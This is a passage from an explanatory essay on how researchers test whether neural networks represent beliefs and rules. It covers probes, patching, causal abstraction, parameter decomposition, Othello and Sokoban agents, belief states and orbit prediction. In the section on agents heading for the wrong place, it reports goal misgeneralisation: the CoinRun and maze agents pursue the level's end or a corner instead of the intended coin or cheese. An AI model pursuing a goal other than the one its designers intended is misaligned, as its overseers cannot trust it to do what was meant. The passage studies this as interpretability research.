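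A patch that has no effect doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the state. B might store each average twice and choose a lever by the mean of the two copies. If a researcher then changes one copy of the left lever's average from 0.8 to 0.5, the mean only falls to 0.65, still well above the right lever's 0.3, so B keeps pressing left. A patch can also change too much, for instance if the researcher copies a whole layer.

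*Causal abstraction* is a more systematic version of this test. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm, matches each of its steps to part of the network, and checks whether changing the part has the same effect as changing the step. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that receives two pairs of items and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results.

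Suppose both pairs match in the first run, but the first pair doesn't match in the second run. If we transfer the algorithm's result for the first pair from the second run into the first run, the algorithm will compare "no match" with "match" and answer "no". If the network works the same way, transferring the corresponding part of its activations should also make it answer "no". The network's *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such transfers after which it gives the same answer as the algorithm.

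The corresponding part can be hard to find because a network may spread one piece of information over many neurons. Researchers therefore train an *alignment map*, a reversible transformation that describes a layer's activations in new coordinates, with a separate group of coordinates for each step. Most studies use linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the old coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones.

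Sutter and colleagues proved that without some such restriction the test is empty. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

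Given these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map under which the network passes the test perfectly. Roughly, if a layer preserves everything about the inputs, the map itself can compute the algorithm's answer after each transfer, then set activations that make the rest of the network produce that answer.

Their experiments suggest that this can happen even in networks that can't do the task. On the matching task, flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy with a network whose weights were still random. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their candidate algorithm checks the order in which the names recur and picks the one that should come next. Using flexible maps, they could align this algorithm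 perfectly with untrained models of every size they tried.

However, the maps did badly when the test sentences contained names missing from their training sentences, which suggests they had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a general step in the model. Linear maps tracked the model's real ability more closely as it developed, and came near to perfect alignment only once the model was fully trained. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in this case but say they cannot formally justify the preference.

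It therefore seems sensible to choose a simple kind of map in advance, test it on inputs unlike those used to train it, and repeat the procedure on an untrained network. If the results are nearly as good for the untrained network, they are better evidence about the map than about what the network learned in training.

### Whether consistent behaviour proves too much

Richens and colleagues raise a different objection, that one way of testing for a world model risks circular reasoning. In this test, researchers alter what they take to be a network's model of the world and expect the network to act as though the world had changed accordingly. Richens and colleagues say that this amounts to assuming that the agent does well under interventions. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that does well under enough interventions must have learned a causal model.

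The objection works against anyone who only assumes that the network will behave consistently, but researchers can test whether it does. If swapping B's averages hadn't changed its presses, they would have had to drop the claim that B uses the averages as estimates of the payoffs. Because the experiment could have counted against the claim, it isn't circular, even if passing it comes close to what we mean by having a model.

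The risk is greater when researchers search for the state to change. Trying hundreds of states, keeping the one that produces the expected behaviour and dismissing the rest as the wrong place to look makes success much more likely. Training an alignment map automates this kind of search, and the results with untrained networks show that it can be badly misleading. Richens and colleagues similarly complain that, with probes, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two together.

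### A fact that no activation stands for

Researchers use all of these methods to look for a state that differs from one case to another, but some of what a network has learned may have no such state. The clearest example is the simplest possible version of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this version in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has no layers, so it lacks the attention layers that normally carry information from earlier words to later ones.

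This model has just two matrices, or tables of weights. The *embedding* matrix turns the current word into a vector, or list of numbers. The *unembedding* matrix turns that vector into a score for each possible next word. Since the model has no access to earlier words, the best it can do is learn how often each word follows any given word.

Suppose "Obama" follows "Barack" with probability 0.9 and "said" follows it with probability 0.03. The model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. The ratio of any two probabilities is therefore e raised to the difference between their scores. Here the ratio should be 0.9/0.03 = 30, so training pushes the difference towards ln 30, or about 3.4.

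A tiny version of the model could achieve this with vectors of two numbers. Say the vector for "Barack" is (2, 1), and the unembedding has the weights (1.5, 0.4) for "Obama" and (0.5, −1) for "said". The scores are

"Obama": 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.4 = 3.4

"said": 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

The fact is in the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices, and neither matrix contains it alone. If we doubled every number in the embedding and halved every number in the unembedding, all the scores would stay the same.

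No activation represents the belief that "Obama" follows "Barack" either. The only activations between input and output are the vector (2, 1), which identifies the current word as "Barack". If we retrain only the unembedding, on text in which "Smith" nearly always follows "Barack", the vector for every word will stay the same. No probe of those vectors could therefore distinguish the old model, which predicts "Obama", from the new one, which predicts "Smith". A probe trained to predict the next word might do well on both models, but only because it learned from its own labels which word follows "Barack".

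Patching doesn't reveal the fact either. If a researcher replaces the vector for "Barack" with the one for "Angela", the model will predict whatever usually follows "Angela". This shows that the model uses the vector to identify the current word, but the patch doesn't change the fact about "Obama". When the input is "Barack", the final scores favour "Obama", but they are the model's output and no later part of the model uses them.

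Elhage and colleagues point out that the same product of matrices forms a direct path from the current word to the output in every transformer. In larger models, this path often seems to help predict word pairs that general rules of grammar don't explain, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Other layers may also add the fact that these words go together to the activations, so a probe could find it there without detecting the direct path.

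### Taking the weights apart

In the simplest transformer, a researcher can find the fact by multiplying the two matrices and looking up the entry for "Barack" and "Obama". With a vocabulary of 50,277 items, the full table would have about 2.5 billion entries, but each would have a clear meaning. This doesn't work for the layers of an ordinary network, because their effect on a vector depends on the input in more complicated ways.

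*Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to split the weights of such networks into meaningful parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first of the recent methods. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) justifies these methods by arguing that if gradient descent writes mechanisms directly into the weights, it is natural to look for them there. The parts must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and only a few should be needed for any given input.

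Researchers first tried decomposition methods on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One such network, described in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), compresses its input features into a smaller number of internal dimensions and then reconstructs them. The correct decomposition has one part for each feature, because the network needs a feature's weights only when that feature is present. Decomposition methods can recover the mechanisms of toy networks of this kind.

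In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a newer method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split 24 of its matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which had an effect. Each piece responds to one pattern in the activations by producing one output pattern. On average, the model needed about 205 pieces at each position in a text.

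Pieces count as unneeded for an input only if they can be removed in any combination, not just all together. The method approximates this test by searching for the combinations whose removal would do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues explain why the test is needed by imagining a decomposition with a made-up part for every training example. It would reproduce the network's outputs perfectly, but only as a look-up table unrelated to how the network works.

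The pieces they found often have recognisable functions. In one test, the text contained an opening angle bracket followed by "u, v", and the model gave a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. Removing two pieces lowered this to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing marks, as though it still detected that something was open but not what kind of bracket.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. One piece of the model responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They changed its output so that the model would follow that character with an "o", which makes a surprised face. The edit worked, but it also disturbed some other predictions, and conventional training on 947 examples gave a better result. They say they picked a favourable case. Still, the piece looks much like one of Cummins's executed rules, because they could change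 what the model does about emoticons without changing how it recognises them.

The method has serious limits. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the pieces rated as needed, it did about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal ruined the output. The researchers didn't decompose the embedding and unembedding matrices, where the simplest transformer stores its fact about "Obama". According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the method has been demonstrated only on networks of up to about 100 million weights, and nobody has checked, in a network where the answer is known, whether it separates the network's real logic from accidental interference between overlapping patterns.

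Even with a perfect decomposition, researchers might not be able to tell whether a piece describes something or is just an instruction, since that is still unresolved for A's single weight.

### Tracing a belief to its training

Researchers can also ask which training examples produced a belief. *Influence functions* estimate how a trained network would differ if one example had counted slightly more or less.

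Suppose the training text for the simplest transformer contains "Barack" 100 times, followed by "Obama" 90 times and by "said" three times. After full training, the model's score for "Obama" after "Barack" exceeds its score for "said" by ln 90 − ln 3, or about 3.40. The slope of ln n is 1/n, so an influence function predicts that deleting one "Barack said" will raise this difference by 1/3, or about 0.33. Retraining without it would actually raise the difference by ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41, because the slope gets steeper as the count falls. Deleting one "Barack Obama" would lower the difference by only about 0.01.

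Retraining a large network for every deleted example would take too much computation, and even the slopes require heavy approximation. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic made such estimates for language models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that a training passage had almost no influence once they reversed the order of its key phrases. This would make sense if those models had stored the information as a one-way rule about what comes next rather than a fact they could use in either direction. The models are long out of date, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

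An influence function can show where a belief came from, but not whether the network represents it. It is also less reliable for a system like A, which chose its own training presses, because the usual calculation treats the rest of the training data as fixed. Deleting an early press would have changed w slightly, which would have changed some of A's later presses.

### Changing the world

Researchers can also test the network without editing it, by freezing its weights and changing its surroundings so that the belief becomes false. If the behaviour then recovers, some running state must have changed, because nothing else in the system could.

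But it may not be the state that researchers had in mind. A learner that switches levers after three presses in a row without food would recover when the payoffs swapped, but it would track only its recent failures, not how often each lever delivers food. In the original box it would make about 96% of its presses on the left lever, so it would look much like B. If the levers delivered food with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, even the better one would often fail three times in a row, and the learner would choose it only about 63% of the time. B's averages would settle around 0.3 and 0.1, as they settled around 0.8 and 0.3 before.

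When behaviour doesn't recover, the system may have a built-in assumption, or it may only have lacked feedback or time, as Hess's chicks perhaps did. It could also represent the fact but be unable to revise that representation.

### Combining the tests

Probes, interventions and changes of surroundings can fail for different reasons, so researchers can learn more by combining them. It makes sense to test behaviour first, to see whether the system depends on the belief at all, and then to use probes, which suggest what to change in an intervention. Here is how this would work for the belief that the left lever gives more reward.

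1. *Make the belief false and check that the system does worse.* Swapping the payoffs cuts both learners' food, so both were relying on the left lever being better.
2. *Keep the weights frozen and see whether behaviour recovers.* A doesn't recover. B does, so its running state must have changed in some useful way.
3. *Look for the state with a simple probe and a control task.* In many boxes, half with a better left lever, the gap between B's averages nearly always shows which lever is better. If a researcher labels the boxes at random, the same probe does little better than chance, because the averages don't identify individual boxes. In A, nothing varies for a probe to read.
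4. *Change the state, having predicted the result.* Exchanging B's averages should make it switch levers until new results correct them. In a larger network, the researcher would also test the alignment map on new payoffs and on an untrained copy.
5. *Test whether the system can put the state to another use.* B can use its averages to judge a third lever, but A can't use w in this way.
6. *If no running state turns up, examine the weights and the training.* In A, they lead to w, whose sign decides which lever A presses and depends on which lever paid better in training.

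By these tests, B represents which lever is better, while A has it as a built-in assumption. A follower of Millikan could accept every result and still say that w represents this fact, because of how w got its value.

The same tests give a different result for the belief that pressing produces food. If a timer releases the food whatever the learner does, and pressing takes effort, both learners keep wasting that effort. A probe trained on B's averages couldn't distinguish such boxes from ones where both levers deliver food at the same rate. B also has no other state to patch, so the researcher would have to look at the rule that makes B press a lever on every turn.

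## What has been found inside trained networks?

The tests of the two levers showed that learner B represents which lever is better, but not that pressing produces the food. In larger networks, there is a similar gap between representing a *state* of the world and representing a *causal rule*. In a board game, "there is a white disc on this square" describes a state, while "trapping a disc changes its colour" is a causal rule, which determines how a move turns one state into the next.

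Researchers have looked for represented states and represented rules inside trained networks. They have mostly studied small networks trained on artificial tasks, so that they know exactly what there is to represent. They have found good evidence of represented states but much weaker evidence of represented rules, partly because most of the experiments could not have detected rules.

### A network that keeps track of a board

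In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves takes some work.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, with no information about colours, lines or the layout of the board, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% afterwards. The researchers also trained a network on data that left out every game starting with one of the four possible opening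 moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so it can't have relied on memorised games.

The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, while a small neural network used as a probe was wrong about only 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about roughly a quarter of squares on an untrained network, so its accuracy on the trained network did not come from the probe alone.

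To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe decoded a board with one square changed. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every missing legal move and every illegal one as an error. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. They also tried a thousand boards that no legal game can produce, which the network could not have seen in training. On these, the edited network averaged 0.06 errors.

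The edits had to cover several layers. In one example, when a disc was changed at one layer, the next layer changed it back, presumably because that layer still had access to the original moves. A researcher who made only the first edit might have wrongly concluded that the network did not use the board.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network maintains a representation of the board, but an essentially nonlinear one. The nonlinearity turned out to depend on how they had labelled the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move, and linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a probe for "black" has to combine the disc's ownership with whose turn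 it is, which a linear probe can't do by adding up activations.

The new labels also made the board easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. They could erase a disc with an average of 0.02 errors. Without an edit, both averages were about 2.7.

These papers use "world model" only in the looser sense of a map of the current board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines a world model as "a representation or a mapping of a world". It also says that networks trained on Othello internalise the game's rules. The networks certainly behave in accordance with the rules, but that doesn't settle whether any part of them represents the rules.

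### How the network works out the board

A person would reconstruct the board by replaying the game one move at a time. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer that did this would need about as many layers as there are moves, and an Othello game has up to 60. This network has eight layers, so it must do something else.

In 2024 a group of researchers looked at individual neurons (units that each produce one activation) in a network trained on Othello games. One neuron responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning that the discs there belong to the player who just moved. This is reasonable, because the new disc may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the move might have been legal because of some other line, in which case later layers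 have to correct the record. The neuron does nothing when the same pattern occurs elsewhere on the board.

The researchers found similar specialisation in the part of the network that chooses legal moves. A total of 1,036 disc patterns can make some move legal. In three of the later layers, neurons each devoted to a single move detected about 75% of those patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves had been played, which is useful because corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a compact general procedure, but their best guess was that it is just a collection of independent heuristics.

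Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts. In the second half of a game, the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. Nearly every empty square may be legal by then, so the network needs less information to predict legal moves. Editing late positions still changed its predictions in the right way, so it was making some use of the board.

The bag of heuristics is compatible with the network representing the board, because some heuristics estimate the board from the moves and others use that estimate to find legal moves. The analysis does undermine the idea that the network represents the *rule* about trapped discs. In Cummins's terms, the network executes many narrow rules that together come close to the real one.

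Suppose we wanted to change the game so that discs trapped along diagonals kept their colour. If a programmer had written a general procedure for trapping discs, we could remove the diagonals from its list of directions. In the network, we would have to find the relevant heuristics for each part of the board, and any we missed would still flip discs. But changing the colour of a disc on the network's board takes only one vector, and the predictions for all the affected moves change too.

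Another finding comes closer to showing that a network represents a cause and its effect. Nanda and colleagues could read from the activations which discs the latest move had flipped. When they removed the information that a disc had been flipped, the network's predictions mostly changed as though the flip had not happened, with 0.49 errors on average compared with 1.69 for the unedited network. So the network represents the effect of a particular move. But that effect is still a fact about the current game, not about what would happen after a different move.

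### Probabilities of hidden states

The moves so far determine the state of an Othello board, but in many tasks the relevant state remains uncertain. In the mathematics of prediction, a *belief state* is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states of its environment. "Belief" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that a system meets philosophers' standards for belief.

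*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a 0 or 1 chosen by a coin toss, and starts again. An observer who arrives at a random time and sees "01" knows that the coin toss is next, because a 0 from a coin toss would have been followed by another 0. An observer who sees "10" can't tell whether the 1 or the 0 came from the coin. Both observers should give the next digit an even chance of being 0, but the first should be certain that the digit after that will be 0, while the second should give it a one-in-four chance.

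Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states. A belief state gives a probability for each hidden state, and because the three probabilities add up to one, it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this process, the possible belief states form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 activations at the end of the network to the triangle, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal, even on the 80% of inputs left out of the fitting. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the best map put every point near the centre, so fitting alone could not have created the pattern.

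They also tested a process that produces two random bits followed by a third bit that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same prediction for the next bit. The distances between the activations closely matched the distances between belief states (R², the share of variation that a fit explains, was 0.95), but matched the differences between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network kept information about the more distant future, even though it was trained only to predict the next bit. The researchers found this pattern only when they combined activations from all the layers, because the last layer no longer needed to distinguish beliefs that led to the same prediction.

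The networks represent these belief states, but the states change according to a rule. After each symbol, an ideal observer multiplies its current probabilities by the process's table of transition probabilities and rescales the results. Shai and colleagues argue that a network must learn to do this updating as well as the structure of the process. But each network learned from a process whose table never changed, so the table could be built into its weights, as the step size is built into learner B.

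*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to two simulated agents, each taking the other's output as its input. If each agent has three hidden states and one agent has three possible actions, an observer needs 26 numbers for a joint belief about the pair, but 10 for separate beliefs about each agent. The paper proves that separate beliefs lose no information if the agents' states start out independent and the observer sees everything they exchange.

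Transformers trained to predict the exchange kept the beliefs separate. Linear probes recovered the belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. To test whether the network used these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues applied *belief patching*. They took the belief about one agent from a different sequence and inserted it into the part of the activations that carried the network's belief about that agent. If the network used the belief, its prediction should then match that of an ideal observer who held the altered belief. The patch closed about 98% of the gap between having no effect and the best the unpatched network could do. Mixing the old belief with the new one gave predictions in between. Patching did not work well for every process they tried.

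When five agents pass messages around a circle, a joint belief could take 59,048 numbers, while separate beliefs would take only 40. The dimensions of the networks' activity closely matched those of separate beliefs. But hiding one agent's actions from the network can prevent the beliefs from being kept separate. When this was done in one set of experiments, the ideal observer needed about 22 dimensions instead of eight, and the networks also used more.

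The word "agent" means very little here, because Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any pair of sequences can be described as the result of two agents interacting. Separate beliefs about two "agents" therefore need not mean that the network has found anything with goals. The experiments used small transformers and processes whose correct belief states the researchers could calculate. They say the next step is to find such beliefs in networks where nobody knows the correct beliefs in advance, which would include ordinary language models. So far, belief patching shows that a network can use a represented belief about an agent's state, but not that it represents how the agent responds to its inputs.

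### Predicting only reward

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, asked whether belief states would appear in networks that learn only to predict reward. They simulated an experiment in which mice smelled an odour and received a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, 10% of trials had no drink. On the other trials, about half the drinks came within two seconds. If none has come by then, an ideal observer should raise the probability of a no-drink trial from 10% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%, and after 2.8 seconds it should be certain that no drink will come.

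The researchers trained recurrent networks with 50 units on this version. After training, a linear map from the networks' activity explained 67% of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs, up from 41% before. The fairly high starting figure is a reason for caution, because even an untrained recurrent network retains traces of recent events, and a fitted map can extract a lot from them.

But networks with only two units also learned to predict reward accurately, and their activity resembled the ideal observer's beliefs much less. Hennig and colleagues conclude that a system can estimate future reward without a belief-like representation. They suggest this may be useful for animals, since tracking every possible hidden state is demanding. In related work, training networks to choose actions under uncertainty reduced the information they carried about hidden facts that didn't affect the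 best action.

Accurate prediction therefore doesn't show whether a network represents the belief state. Whether it does depends partly on the network's capacity. Comparing networks trained on the two versions of the task also reveals a rule built into the weights. In one version the drink sometimes failed to come, and in the other it always came. When a network from either version is given the odour and no drink follows, its activity eventually settles back to where it was before the odour. This took longer in every network trained without failures than in any network trained with them. All the networks received the same input in this test, so the difference must come from their weights, which encode different assumptions about how long it is worth waiting.

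### Plans in an agent without a separate model

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Programs that plan in such games often have a separate model of the environment, which predicts the result of each possible action. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a *model-free* agent, meaning one whose designers gave it no such model. It had learned from 250 million steps of play.

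Bush and colleagues guessed that if the agent planned, it would record its plan square by square. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Neither direction is visible on the board, because both depend on what the agent does later. The probes were far more accurate when given the agent's activations than when given the board itself.

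When the researchers drew the results on the board, they saw paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. Forcing the agent to stand still for five steps before its first move made the paths better predictions of what it eventually did.

They then designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added vectors from the probes to the activations to try to make the agent take the long route, which it would not normally do. Depending on the layer, this worked 90% to 99% of the time for the agent's own path and 56% to 81% of the time for the path of a box. Random vectors of about the same size worked about 30% of the time in most cases but 4% of the time for boxes at the final layer, so the advantage of the probe vectors for boxes was clearest at that layer.

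This is stronger evidence than a representation of the board, because the agent represents what its actions will lead to. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report a related result in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The chess program Leela's network represents good future moves and relies on these representations for its output in some positions.

But an agent can represent the consequences of its actions without representing the rule it uses to predict them. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions, whatever method it uses to make the predictions. Their evidence for evaluation comes mainly from examples where the agent replaces a poor path with a better one. To do this reliably, the agent must somehow take into account that a box moves when the agent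 walks into it. The probes read where boxes will go, and none was designed to find a state that represents this rule.

This agent's rule may still be more general than the Othello network's rule about trapped discs. Most of the agent's layers are convolutional, so they apply the same weights at every square. If the agent learns in one part of the board that walking into a box moves it, the same calculation is available everywhere else. That could help explain why it can plan in levels with extra boxes, which did not appear in its training. But this generality comes from the architecture its designers chose. The agent could have a general rule in its weights and still have no activation that represents it.

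### Orbits without a law of gravity

Most of these experiments tested what a network represents about the current situation. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) instead tested whether a network that had learned to predict planetary orbits very accurately had also learned the law that governs them. Under that law, Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

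Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, gives a trained network a little information about a new task and examines how it extrapolates. A network that had learned Newton's law should tend to predict Newtonian forces from limited data, but this one did not. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its force predictions, they got a nonsensical law.

Accurate predictions could come from something other than a law of force. Suppose a planet moves at a steady speed round a circle centred on the sun, and covers a sixth of the circle between observations. If it starts due east of the sun, its successive positions east, as fractions of the radius, are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. After the first two, each value equals the previous one minus the one before that. The same subtraction works for the planet's position north of the sun. A predictor could therefore use this subtraction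 and be exactly right forever without representing mass, distance or force.

But the subtraction would give the wrong answers if the sun's mass doubled. At the same distance, a planet would then have to cover about 85 degrees between observations, instead of 60, to stay in a circular orbit. Newton's law covers both cases, so it matters whether a network has learned the law or only the regular shapes that the law produces.

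The orbit network still encodes a good deal about gravity. Newton worked out the inverse-square law from the way planets move, so in principle a physicist could work it out from the network's accurate predictions. But as with the theorem by Richens and colleagues, an observer may be able to work out something from a system's behaviour that the system doesn't use in its own calculations. Vafa and colleagues' result suggests that the network can't readily use the law, at least when the new task involves forces. They also found that networks that did better on their test did better when later trained on tasks that depended on the underlying model. So the test seems to measure something useful beyond whether a network uses the same formula as a physicist.

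This result is at most indirect evidence that no activation represents Newton's law, because the network might contain a state that the new task did not draw on. But anyone who claims that this network represents the law would need to explain why it extrapolates so badly when predicting forces.

### Agents that head for the wrong place

Built-in assumptions are easier to notice when they make an agent fail. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but often passed the coin and carried on to the end.

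The agent acts as though the coin is at the right. We could say that it wants the coin and has a false belief about where it is, or that it wants to reach the end of the level. We can't choose between these descriptions from its behaviour alone, just as we couldn't for learner A. Langosco and colleagues describe the failure as *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. But if the agent does have a belief about the coin, it often keeps that belief even when the coin is in plain view.

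Moving the coin in even a small proportion of the training levels made the failure much less common. Without that change, running right always worked, so training did not favor an agent whose direction depended on the coin's position. Once the position varied, an agent that tracked it got more reward.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always near the top-right corner. In 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues tested this agent with the cheese in other places, and it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven *channels* partway through the network that tracked where the cheese was. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like the maze. By changing a single activation in one of these channels, they could often draw the agent towards another square, as though the cheese had moved there. This worked especially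 well for squares along the route to the corner.

So the agent represents the location of the cheese in a form that researchers can read and change. Its attraction to the corner looks more like a built-in assumption, since it remains even when the cheese is elsewhere. The division isn't perfectly clean, because Turner and colleagues also found that adding a certain pattern of activations made the agent head for the corner more often. The tendency to go to the corner seems built in, but the routes there differ from maze to maze, so the network presumably needs some running information about them.

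The eleven channels track where the cheese is, but not that reaching it brings a reward. The agent didn't need to represent that fact because cheese brought a reward in every maze it solved, just as the CoinRun agent didn't need to represent the position of a coin that never moved.

### What evidence of a represented rule would look like

This may explain why researchers have found so many represented states and so few represented rules. In most of these experiments, the state varied constantly while the rules stayed the same. Trapped discs always changed colour, and boxes always moved when the agent pushed them. A network can build such rules into its weights and do just as well as one that infers them in every game. There is then nothing for a probe to read, as with learner A's weight. So the lack of evidence mostly reflects the kinds of experiment researchers have run, and is only weak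 evidence that networks can't represent causal rules.

The clearest positive evidence comes from networks whose training varied the relation between actions and results. For example, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a recurrent network on thousands of bandits. Its activations carried information about how much reward the current bandit's arms tended to give, which is a small causal fact about the results of an action. But like learner B, the network could not compare pulling an arm with doing nothing.

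A richer experiment could train an Othello network on both ordinary games and games in which discs trapped along diagonals keep their colour. The network would have to infer from the early moves which kind of game it was in. Researchers could look for an activation that recorded this, switch it mid-game without changing the board, and check whether the predicted moves changed across the whole board.

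Even a perfect result would leave some doubt, because the activation might only select one of two separate collections of heuristics, much as Dennett's lift switches to its weekend routine. The lift has no general understanding of timetables, so it couldn't work out a sensible routine for a public holiday.

To rule out a switch between memorised routines, researchers would need to test the network on a rule absent from its training. They could train it on orbits under many force laws that weaken with distance at different rates, leaving out a middle range of rates. If they found a state that recorded the rate, they could set it to a value in the missing range and compare the predicted orbits with the correct ones. A network that only switched between routines would probably predict the wrong orbits. Ehrlich and colleagues did something similar when they blended two beliefs and got intermediate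 predictions, but those beliefs were about an agent's current state, and the rules that governed the agent stayed the same.

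## Can a system come to represent and report what training built into it?

A child can learn to count a pile of buttons correctly before knowing that six is more than four. In a way the counting routine already contains that fact, because a bigger pile always takes more steps to count. At first the child can use the fact only by counting, but later the child can tell which of two numbers is larger without any buttons.

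In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that changes like this, which she called *representational redescription*, are a basic part of human development. Her *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994) describes the process as information *in* a mind gradually becoming explicit knowledge *to* that mind. According to *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, children first build a procedure that works. They then recode it in a different, more analytic format, even though it already works, and later recode the result. They end up with versions at several levels and can pick the one that suits the task.

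In a 1970s experiment, Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder asked children to balance blocks on a narrow bar, including some with a weight hidden in one end. Children of four or five mostly balanced them by feel. Six-year-olds often failed with the weighted blocks because they put every block on the bar at its midpoint and gave up when it fell. Children of eight or nine succeeded again and could explain why. The six-year-olds seem to have turned their earlier success into a theory that things balance in the middle, and to have trusted it over what they felt. So acting on a represented belief can work less well than using the skill it came from.

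On Karmiloff-Smith's (1986) account, the ability to put something into words comes last. She compared what children say about language with how they spontaneously correct their own speech, since a child may change "a" to "the" for a good reason without being able to explain it. If she is right, a system's failure to report something is weak evidence that it doesn't represent it.

*Beyond representational redescription* objects that several of the theory's central terms, including "implicit information", elude definition. Carassa and Tirassa argued that the theory concerns how people use their knowledge, not how they represent it. A child who at first only counts and later compares numbers might have had the same representation all along and found a new use for it. This objection matters less if, as Clark and Clapin hold, information is explicit when a system can use it easily and in various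 ways.

Karmiloff-Smith herself thought that the neural networks of her day modelled children's first learning rather well but not the redescription that followed.

### Stating a rule that no example contained

With language models, researchers can run a version of this experiment knowing exactly what the extra training contained. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places, including Paris, that had only code names such as "City 50337". A single distance puts a place somewhere on a circle, so no one example identified the city. The researchers also added random errors to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the unknown one.

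The training never included a question about what City 50337 was. When the researchers asked, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. A model that had learned the five cities but not which code matched each one would have been right about 20% of the time. The models also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. None of the training examples mentioned food, so the models must have connected the codes with things they already knew.

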